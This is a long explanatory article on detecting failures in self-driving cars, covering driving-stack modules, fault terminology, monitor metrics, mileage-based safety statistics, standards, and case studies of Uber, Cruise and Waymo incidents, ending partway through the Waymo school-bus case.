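# Failure detection in autonomous driving

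## The parts of a self-driving system and the meanings of failure

Failure detection in autonomous driving means finding out when a self-driving system is driving wrongly or is about to. Engineers do some of this before a vehicle reaches the road, by searching for situations that the system handles badly. The rest happens on board, where a *runtime monitor*, a program that runs alongside the driving software and checks it, raises an alarm when its checks suggest a failure. The field grew out of dependable computing and machine learning, and it uses terms from both for things going wrong. These terms don't correspond well, and mixing them causes a good deal of confusion.

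### One scene, module by module

A car is driving itself at 17 mph down a street with a van parked at the curb. A pedestrian steps out from behind the van, 9 meters ahead. The car covers 7.6 meters a second, so it would reach the pedestrian in a little over a second.

Engineers call this car the *ego vehicle*, and the chain of software that turns its sensor data into steering, throttle and braking the *driving stack*. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual parts. The first is sensing, which uses cameras, radar, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), satellite positioning, and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and turning. The sensors make up for one another's weaknesses. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the robotaxi operator Waymo, lidar supplies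 3D shape, cameras supply color and text, and radar supplies speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. At the critical moment here, though, only the edge of a person is visible beside a large van, so the cameras capture just a shoulder and a shoe, and the lidar gets only a handful of laser returns.

*Perception* turns those signals into objects. It locates the ego vehicle, often by matching lidar points against a stored map, and finds lanes, traffic lights and other road users, mostly with neural networks. In this scene, it should add to its output a pedestrian 9 meters ahead who is walking toward the car's lane. *Prediction* forecasts how that pedestrian will move over the next few seconds. (Tang and colleagues treat prediction as part of planning, but many researchers treat it as a separate module.) The *planner* chooses a path and a speed at several scales, from the route across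 town, to decisions such as yielding or changing lanes, to the exact speed and steering for the next moments. Here it should yield and brake hard. *Control* converts the plan into brake and steering commands.

Each module depends on the one before it. If perception merges the pedestrian with the van, the pedestrian is missing from its list of objects, so prediction doesn't forecast their movement. The planner then produces a plan that would be sensible if the lane were empty, control follows it precisely, and the car hits the pedestrian.

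An *end-to-end model* performs most of these tasks in a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or, in some designs, a steering command. Training determines what passes between the network's layers, so engineers do not specify what perception must pass to prediction. A purely end-to-end network need not produce a list of detected objects that an engineer could check for the missing pedestrian. It produces a *latent representation*, meaning the numbers it computes internally, and a path. The path shows whether the car would slow down, but an engineer cannot tell from the path alone whether the error arose in detecting the pedestrian, predicting their next step or choosing the speed.

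Real designs often fall between the two. *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied research models that keep separate groups of internal numbers for other road users, the ego vehicle and the map. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its system end to end but also has it output explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer verifies each proposed path. Waymo also splits the work by speed, running a fast sensor-fusion module alongside a slower vision-language model that considers the scene as a whole. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov explained why using nearly the scene above, in which an object appears from behind a parked car.

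Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further toward a single network. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo competes with these companies, and its post gives no test results to support the claim.

### Fault, error and failure

The standard definitions come from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets them out as a chain. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or presumed cause of the error. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, if the detector loses a pedestrian for a single frame and the tracking software fills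 the gap, the system has had an error, but the car still brakes on time.

A 2021 recall of Tesla's driver-assistance software followed the whole chain. The fault was a software release of October 23, 2021 that broke communication between two onboard chips when the car woke from a low-power mode, according to the recall report quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Fixes Full Self-Driving Beta Software Issue* (2021). The errors came next: neural networks on one chip ran less consistently than they should, and the software could compute negative speeds for nearby vehicles. The failure, in the words of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, was "false FCW and AEB events", that is, collision warnings and emergency braking with no reason for either. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the United States.)

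Driving researchers use the words more loosely. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) uses "fault" and "failure" interchangeably. A workable compromise is to use "fault" for a defect or wrong state inside a component, and "failure" for wrong behavior by a module or the whole vehicle. Each mention of a failure then has to specify whether the module or the vehicle failed. For example, a detector fails when it misses a pedestrian, but the vehicle fails only if it drives wrongly.

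Tesla's case is a hardware or software fault, in which something did not run as its makers intended. Engineers have long built detectors for such faults, and *A Systematic Review on Risk Management and Enhancing Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes detectors for drifting satellite positioning, abnormal actuators and damaged windings in drive motors.

A component can also run exactly as designed and return a wrong result, which engineers call a *failure of the intended functionality*. Antonante and colleagues give the example of a neural network that executes without any flaw in its code or its hardware and still errs on an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the data that trained it. A pedestrian detector whose training images mostly showed whole people might return nothing for a shoulder and a shoe. No program crashes and no error message appears. (Two safety standards,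 ISO 26262 for electronics and ISO 21448 for intended functionality, divide the ground along roughly this line.)

A sound component can also fail because it is used in the wrong conditions. Developers restrict a driving system to an *operational design domain*, the set of roads, weather and other conditions for which they built it. For example, a camera-based lane finder may work well on dry highways, which are all its makers promised. If a driver switches it on in deep snow and it fails, the mistake was using it there, and it would be unfair to call the lane finder defective. The remedy is to check the conditions rather than the output.

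Real cases do not always fit one category. In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a Waymo recall that followed several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. These incidents could count as wrong results or as driving outside the design domain, depending on how Waymo had defined the domain.

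"Correct" is also hard to define because a system can meet its specification and still fail if the specification is inadequate, as Avižienis and colleagues recognize. Something close to the van scene happened in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. A 9-year-old crossed quickly between two vehicles queued near an elementary school, and a driverless Waymo car traveling at 17 mph braked but struck the child, who reported minor injuries. The preliminary report from the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It places the crash in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that its technology detected the child immediately as the child began to emerge. NHTSA still opened an investigation into whether the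 car exercised appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Even if every module worked as specified, the car may have been going too fast for that street at that hour, and a monitor that compares the system with its own specification would not have detected a failure.

### Detecting, identifying, anticipating, searching

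*Fault detection* means deciding whether anything in the system is wrong, and *fault identification* means working out which component is wrong and how. In the van scene, a monitor detects a fault when it finds lidar returns where the camera detector lists no object. It identifies the fault only if it can also determine whether the camera detector missed a person or the lidar picked up a cloud of exhaust.

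Antonante and colleagues give practical reasons for identifying which component failed. Faults differ in severity, so the right response may depend on the component. Designers also learn where to focus their effort, and regulators can trace responsibility after an accident. Antonante and colleagues also distinguish faulty outputs from faulty modules. Knowing that an obstacle list is unreliable helps the car immediately, while knowing that the camera detector produced it mostly helps people later.

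Anticipation is a different task because nothing has to be wrong yet. Liang and colleagues define it as predicting, from currently available information, a serious failure within a short window, which they set at two seconds. They label a moment in a simulated drive "failure ahead" if a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route follows within that time. In the van example, a good anticipating monitor would raise its score while the pedestrian was still out of view, because the planned speed left no room to react if someone appeared.

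All of that happens during the drive, but engineers can also search for failures before deployment, which is called *falsification*. In a simulator, they might vary the van's position, the pedestrian's walking speed and the light until the car hits the pedestrian. The search produces a list of situations the car needs to handle better, but it doesn't raise an alarm on the road.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

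Most monitors output a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 frames (single time steps of the drive), 20 of which are failures, and produces the counts below.

| | Failure frames | Harmless frames | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| No alarm | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 49 alarms on harmless frames are *false positives*, and the 5 silent failures are *false negatives*. *Recall* is the share of failures that set off an alarm, here 15 of 20, or 75%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, 15 of 64, or 23%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless frames that set off an alarm, 49 of 980, or 5%. Even at that rate, more than three in four alarms are false, because harmless frames outnumber failures 49 to 1. Accuracy is misleading here for the same reason, since this monitor is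 right on 94.6% of frames, but one that never raised an alarm would be right on 98%.

False positives can also cause harm. During a Pony.ai test run in Fremont, California, on October 28, 2021, a diagnostic check mistook rounding errors for a mismatch in the self-driving car's location. The location was correct, but the check shut the driving system down, and the car hit a street sign on the median less than two and a half seconds later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016*.

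Lowering the threshold catches more failures but adds false alarms, so researchers also want measures that cover every threshold at once. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless frame. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Average precision* is the mean of the precision values measured at each failure in a list of frames sorted from highest score to lowest. Guessing gives roughly the share of frames that are failures, which is 0.02 in the table.

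AUROC and average precision can differ greatly when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor ranks 98 harmless frames first, then all 20 failures, then the other 882 harmless frames. Each failure outranks 882 of the 980 harmless frames, so the AUROC is 0.90, which looks excellent. But the average precision is only about 0.09, because 98 false alarms come before the first failure.

Published results show the same pattern. For one driving model, Liang and colleagues' monitor reached an AUROC of 0.833 and an area under the precision-recall curve (a measure closely related to average precision) of 0.261. A rival monitor that ranked frames no better than chance scored 0.080 on the second measure, which is roughly the score to expect from guessing.

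*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) reports a lower AUROC, 0.780, but a far higher average precision, 0.761, for one monitor of a network that draws lane maps. The average precision was higher because failures were common in that test, not because the monitor was better. A frame counted as a failure if its predicted lanes were, on average, more than half a meter from the true ones. When Advani and colleagues raised that limit from 0.3 to 0.75 meters, the share of failing frames fell from 80% to 14%, although the network's output was unchanged. Average precision therefore means very little without the share of failures.

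Frames are also an odd unit for measuring detection, because the two seconds before a collision contain dozens of them and one timely alarm may be enough. At a false-positive rate of at most 5%, Liang and colleagues' monitor flagged 30% of the failure frames for that same driving model but gave some warning before 50% of the failure events. Neither figure converts directly into false alarms per hour of driving, which is what a passenger would notice.

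### Recorded drives and simulated ones

All these counts depend on deciding which frames were failures, and the criterion varies with the kind of test. In an *open-loop* test, the planner receives recorded sensor data, and researchers compare its plan, which never moves the car, with what the human driver did. Advani and colleagues tested a planner this way on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. For their main measure, they counted a failure when the planned path was, on average, more than 2 meters from the recorded one.

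Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but distance from a human's path is a poor measure of danger. A plan that brakes for the pedestrian earlier than the human did can score as badly as one that brakes too late. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. Much recorded driving is also so uneventful that, as Advani and colleagues note, a planner called AD-MLP gets competitive nuScenes scores from the ego vehicle's motion alone, even though it cannot detect pedestrians.

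In a *closed-loop* test, the vehicle follows its plan in a simulator, other road users can react, and a small mistake can grow into a large one. Liang and colleagues used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the driving simulator CARLA, where a failure is an event such as a collision or running a red light. Such failures are much closer to what people care about. However, closed-loop testing takes more resources to run, and its value depends on how realistic the simulator is. Antonante and colleagues wrote in 2022 that building a realistic simulator was still an open problem, in some respects harder than self-driving itself. Closed-loop scores are also hard to compare across driving models, because different models have different accidents even on the same routes, so their monitors are tested on different sets of failures.

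## Why researchers turned to failure detection

Engineers can fix the failures they find in testing. A runtime monitor exists for the ones they did not find. Researchers usually make the case for monitors in a paragraph or two at the start of a paper. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Learned components will meet situations that their designers did not list.
2. Testing cannot rule out the failures that remain.
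3. A monitor can be simpler than the component it watches, or can fail independently of it.
4. After an alarm, the car can do something safer than carrying on.
5. The alarms prevent more harm than they cause.

There is good evidence that some failures remain after design and testing. It is much less certain that a monitor would catch them or that catching them would help.

### Situations nobody listed

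A programmer who writes a braking rule can also write down when it applies, but a neural network learns from examples and so has no such description. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes three further difficulties: engineers struggle to trace why a network gave a particular output, images vary in too many ways for anyone to validate the whole operational design domain, and a network can be wrong with high confidence. One of the paper's examples is a dog crossing the road. Cityscapes, a public collection of labeled street images, has no category for dogs, so a network trained on it cannot label the dog correctly.

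*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) describes a subtler case. Two scenes have similar stretches of free road ahead, but in one, a school has just let out and a school bus is waiting across the street. A careful driver would slow down there, though perhaps not on a public holiday.

One objection is that a large fleet soon encounters almost every situation. According to Waymo, a fleet driving millions of miles a week regularly encounters pedestrians appearing from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights. Designers soon add such frequent events to their list. Ullrich and colleagues also see promise in foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, which may cope better with unfamiliar situations. Both points are fair, and unlisted situations should become rarer.

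But networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote, the best image classifier mislabeled about 9% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, although they were of the same kind as its training pictures. A car captures a pedestrian in many frames and with several sensors, so that figure is a poor guide to how often cars would crash. It does suggest a better version of the premise that is hard to dispute: learned components will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can list in advance exactly when.

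### How many miles would be enough

Antonante and colleagues list four kinds of evidence that the industry offers for safety: simulation, scenario tests, disengagements and miles driven. Scenario tests cover only the scenarios that someone thought of. A disengagement occurs when a safety driver takes over to prevent a hazard. Fewer disengagements suggest that the driving is improving but don't establish that it is safe. Miles on public roads seem more promising because the scenarios arise naturally and researchers can count actual crashes, but deaths are very rare per mile, which makes this evidence difficult to use.

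Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, calculated how many miles it would take. Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the chance of getting through that mile without one. If all miles are alike and independent, the chance of driving n miles without a fatal failure is Rⁿ. A system whose true failure rate was F could still have a clean record by luck, with probability Rⁿ, so n has to be large enough to make that luck improbable. For a confidence level C, set Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solve:

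n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3.0, and the denominator is about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing them gives 275 million miles. Dividing 3 by F gives nearly the same result and is easier to remember. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

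A single death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Injuries are far easier to study because they are more common. About 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is below the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles.

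Critics have raised two objections to the calculation. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions, from RAND and the companies Mobileye and Volvo, rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above. A more serious objection appears in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list. According to the post, earlier precautions already justify some confidence in a car before it goes on the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. The post still describes such calculations as a useful check on companies that claim great safety on very little evidence.

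### The miles driven by late 2026

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project, now called Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports a pace of 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, the total would have passed 275 million in early July and reached about 350 million by the start of December.

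This leaves the question of deaths open. The 275 million figure applies only to a record with no fatal failures, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. The company says it has too few miles for a statistically significant finding on fatalities. The 1.09 benchmark also covers all types of American roads and vehicles, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

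The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes through June 2026 with those of human drivers in the same areas, and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
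| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

In the top row, that means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The advantage has also lasted as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, that found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury.

These figures come from the company itself, though it publishes the data behind them. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published an outside check in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in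 Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. According to the study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, the driverless cars were also unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

Some of the fall in injuries may come from empty cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo answers this kind of objection by pointing to airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the airbag figures also fell by 82%. A more lasting limitation, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results also cover only one company. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according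 to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

All of Waymo's figures combine years of software releases, while a passenger rides with only the current one. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles make up most of the total. But Antonante and colleagues point out that a safety argument based on mileage should start again with every software update, which quickly becomes impractical.

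Suppose one release runs on the whole fleet for a quarter, or 50 million miles. Even if it caused deaths at the average human rate, there would be a 58% chance of no deaths in that time. If an update doubled Waymo's rate of serious crashes, the expected number for the quarter would rise from about one-half to about one, a change too small to distinguish from chance. But crashes with any injury are common enough to track. The fleet would have about 34 in a quarter at its present rate and about 190 at the human rate.

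Evidence from earlier releases should still count for something after an update, since most of the system may be unchanged and Waymo evaluates each new release against acceptance criteria before deploying it. How much it should count is a matter of judgment, and a single faulty release was enough to cause Tesla's 2021 recall.

Researchers have learned a good deal about injuries from road miles, but they cannot yet learn much about deaths or about software released last month. A crash rate is also an average over millions of miles, so however good it is, it cannot be used to alert a particular car that its detector has just missed someone.

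### A simpler or independent check

Ferreira and colleagues call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors, because a simple program is easier to make reliable. They give the example of a mobile factory robot that must not hit anyone. The monitor only has to compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle, so an engineer can check the program line by line.

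A safety monitor that relies on a simple laser signal works badly on a street. An emergency-braking system should stop for a pedestrian but may need to slow only slightly for a moving vehicle, and the laser signal does not distinguish the two. If the monitor stopped the car for everything, the car would be nearly useless. Telling people from vehicles would probably require a camera and another neural network, which would have the same weaknesses that made a monitor necessary.

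A monitor can be simpler than the system it checks, because checking whether two detectors agree is easier than detecting pedestrians. Antonante and colleagues built monitors that use only the results of checks on the modules' outputs, without modeling how each module works. These monitors typically ran in under five milliseconds.

Independence would help even more than simplicity, because it would reduce the test mileage needed. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles and a monitor misses one error in 100. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the causes of the errors, an undetected error happens once in a million miles. Showing this directly would take about 3 million miles without an undetected error. Testing the two parts separately would take about 30,000 miles without a dangerous error and 300 staged errors, all caught by the monitor.

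Now suppose that most errors on real roads happen in fog, and that fog also impairs the monitor, so that it misses half of them. Undetected errors then occur once in 20,000 miles, and the staged tests will not reveal this unless they include enough fog. Some published methods explicitly assume that errors are limited. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) notes that looking for inconsistencies works only if enough of the system's decisions are correct. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) assumes that at least one module got the right answer. Engineers therefore have to demonstrate each monitor's independence and cannot assume it just because the monitor is a separate program.

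### Acting on an alarm

Yatbaz and colleagues describe two responses to an alarm, depending on the car's level of automation. A Level 3 car, which drives itself but keeps a person in the driver's seat, can hand control to that person. A Level 4 car, which needs no human supervision within its design domain, performs a minimum-risk maneuver, such as pulling over.

Either response takes time. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by roughly 7 meters per second every second, so a two-second warning is just enough to stop a car at 30 mph. A car at 65 mph would still be going about 34 mph. Stopping can also be the more dangerous choice. In the Pony.ai crash in Fremont, a false alarm shut down a system that had been working correctly.

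The car's response to a detected failure does not have to be perfect to be worthwhile. A collision at 34 mph is far less deadly than one at 65. In simulated drives that recreated realistic failures, Antonante and colleagues found that their monitors gave enough notice to stop the car before an accident. The right response also depends on what has gone wrong. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a backup sensor can stand in for a broken camera but does not help a network that misreads an overturned truck. If the network has no category for the object, looking again may not produce a better answer, so the car has to act cautiously without knowing what is in front of it. A useful response is easiest to expect on city streets, where speeds are low and there is often somewhere to stop.

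Antonante, Veer and colleagues write that perception fails so often that falling back to a safety maneuver every time would be "prohibitively detrimental" to the car's performance. They propose raising an alarm only when the failure makes the car's plan riskier. For example, the system would raise an alarm if perception missed a vehicle in the car's path, but not if it missed one that the car doesn't plan to go near.

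This helps, but the premise becomes harder to satisfy as the driving improves. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If a monitor prevented half of them, a generous assumption because the rate includes crashes that other drivers caused, it would prevent one in about 3 million miles. A monitor that also raised a false alarm every 1,000 miles would raise about 3,000 for each crash it prevented. It would do more harm than good if more than one of those false alarms led to an injury crash. Easing off the accelerator at each alarm would probably cause fewer crashes than that, but stopping hard in fast traffic might cause more.

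### What the standards ask for

A manufacturer might also build a monitor because a standard requires one. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, requires mechanisms that detect faults in a vehicle's electronics and software in time for the vehicle to reach a safe state. Antonante and colleagues argue that the standard focuses on electronic systems rather than algorithms, and so does not readily apply to fully autonomous vehicles.

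ISO 21448, a full international standard since 2022, covers failures of the intended functionality. It calls for manufacturers to reduce the risk from functions that prove inadequate in unexpected conditions, and to keep looking for such problems once vehicles are in use. Antonante and colleagues found the guidance in its preliminary version high-level. They also reported that both ISO standards were intended for self-driving vehicles with a human supervisor.

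The safety standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, is aimed at vehicles without a human driver. It requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. It does not prescribe a technology, so a developer can use a runtime monitor as part of the argument but does not have to.

Two newer ISO documents are specifications, which rank below full international standards. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design and validation of automated driving systems as a whole. Regulations can go further because they bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to check itself for failures while it drives and to bring the car to a stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. UN regulators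 have since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

### Whether attention has grown, and why

Researchers often write that interest in failure detection is rising. Antonante, Veer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that detecting perception failures while the car drives had "gained increasing attention." Ullrich and colleagues say that safety assurance for AI, a wider field that includes testing and certification, has become significantly more important. Such remarks are weak evidence, since authors have an incentive to present their subject as timely. Yatbaz and colleagues, also in 2023, called the subject increasingly important but said it had "received limited attention" compared with testing, verification and better training data.

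The surveys are somewhat better evidence, because a survey needs a body of work to review. Ferreira and colleagues discuss six earlier reviews that deal at least partly with monitoring machine-learning systems. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles*, cover failures of the intended functionality more broadly. The literature has probably grown, but machine learning as a whole has grown enormously over the same years, and neither the surveys nor the authors' remarks establish that failure detection has taken a larger share of it. Establishing that would require comparing yearly counts of failure-detection papers with the growth of the wider field.

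The most convincing cause is the use of learned components, which made detectors for broken parts insufficient. Ullrich and colleagues argue that in a highly automated car, either the AI components never make an error, or something has to detect their errors and intervene. A traffic-sign reader that only informs a driver can be wrong occasionally, but deployment made error detection pressing by removing the person who used to intervene.

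Universities have no robotaxi fleets but produce much of the published work, probably because they can use public simulators and datasets. Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors in the open simulator LGSVL on Apollo, an open driving stack from the Chinese company Baidu. The later study by Antonante, Veer and colleagues used 100 failure scenarios built in nuPlan, a public planning benchmark. These tools also influence which failures people study, since a researcher can only detect failures that the simulator or dataset can represent.

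Standards seem to have contributed vocabulary more than methods. Wang and colleagues organize their survey around safety of the intended functionality, the concept defined in ISO 21448, but none of the three older standards provides a method for building a failure detector for a perception network.

Researchers most readily cite accidents as their reason for studying failure detection. Antonante and colleagues and Yatbaz and colleagues both open with the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Yatbaz and colleagues present the death as a perception failure, but Antonante and colleagues quote the NTSB's finding of an "inadequate safety culture," a problem that no onboard monitor could have fixed.

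## Failures on public roads from 2018 to 2026

Four failures on American roads are documented well enough to reconstruct what the cars detected and what they did next. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged one in 2023. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026, and into closed freeway lanes in 2026. These cases are not a fair sample, because investigators look hardest at failures that hurt someone or were filmed. Much of the technical detail also comes from the companies themselves.

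### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had modified was driving itself along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking a bicycle across the road, far from any crosswalk. The NTSB's accident report lists how the software classified her, starting with the first radar detection.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
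|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
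| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors worked, and the car tracked Herzberg until it hit her. The failure was in the software, which discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. This removed the evidence that she was moving across the road. The software then predicted her path from how objects with the new label usually move. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary because such an object had no usual goal.

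The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not consider jaywalkers. A correct label might have helped if it had lasted, because the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it continuously classified as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner prepared to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit. Uber's design then suppressed braking for one second while the system verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. The operator got no alert when the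 delay began. When it ended, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds puts the car about 22 meters from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. Tempe police found that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 meters. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so without these rules the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

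The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The operator was supposed to be the safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down 23 times in the previous three minutes and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019).

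The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which would have been a simpler, separate check of the kind that advocates of monitors want, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, but they agree fairly well with the braking distances.

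After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar scene, because Uber already knew this one when it made the changes.

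### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to Luu's notes on the outside investigation, the car hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her stuck underneath. It dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

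Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with regulators and the press. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was and misidentified both the part of the car that had hit her and its own position. Together, these errors led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

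The car detected the collision but classified it as an impact on its side, which was an error of fault identification rather than fault detection. Its software was designed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact. That is a sensible response to a scraped door, but here it dragged the woman and did more harm than staying put would have.

Exponent also concluded that a human driver would have done better. That seems right, especially for the second movement, because a driver who has just seen a person fall in front of the hood and then can't see her has an obvious reason not to pull forward. The public version of the analysis is redacted, so outsiders can't easily work out how much each error contributed.

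Nobody was at the wheel to notice the failure, so it was left to Cruise's staff, and then regulators, to recognize it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. One stated reason was that Cruise had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car pulled forward and dragged the woman. In January 2024, a judge at the state's utilities commission ordered Cruise to submit the law firm's findings, and the company released them to the public.

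### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo gave an unusually specific explanation in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that tries to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This feature relies on predictions of what other road users intend to do. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed those predictions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved out of the way. The feature was older than the release and had not caused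 this behavior before the predictions changed.

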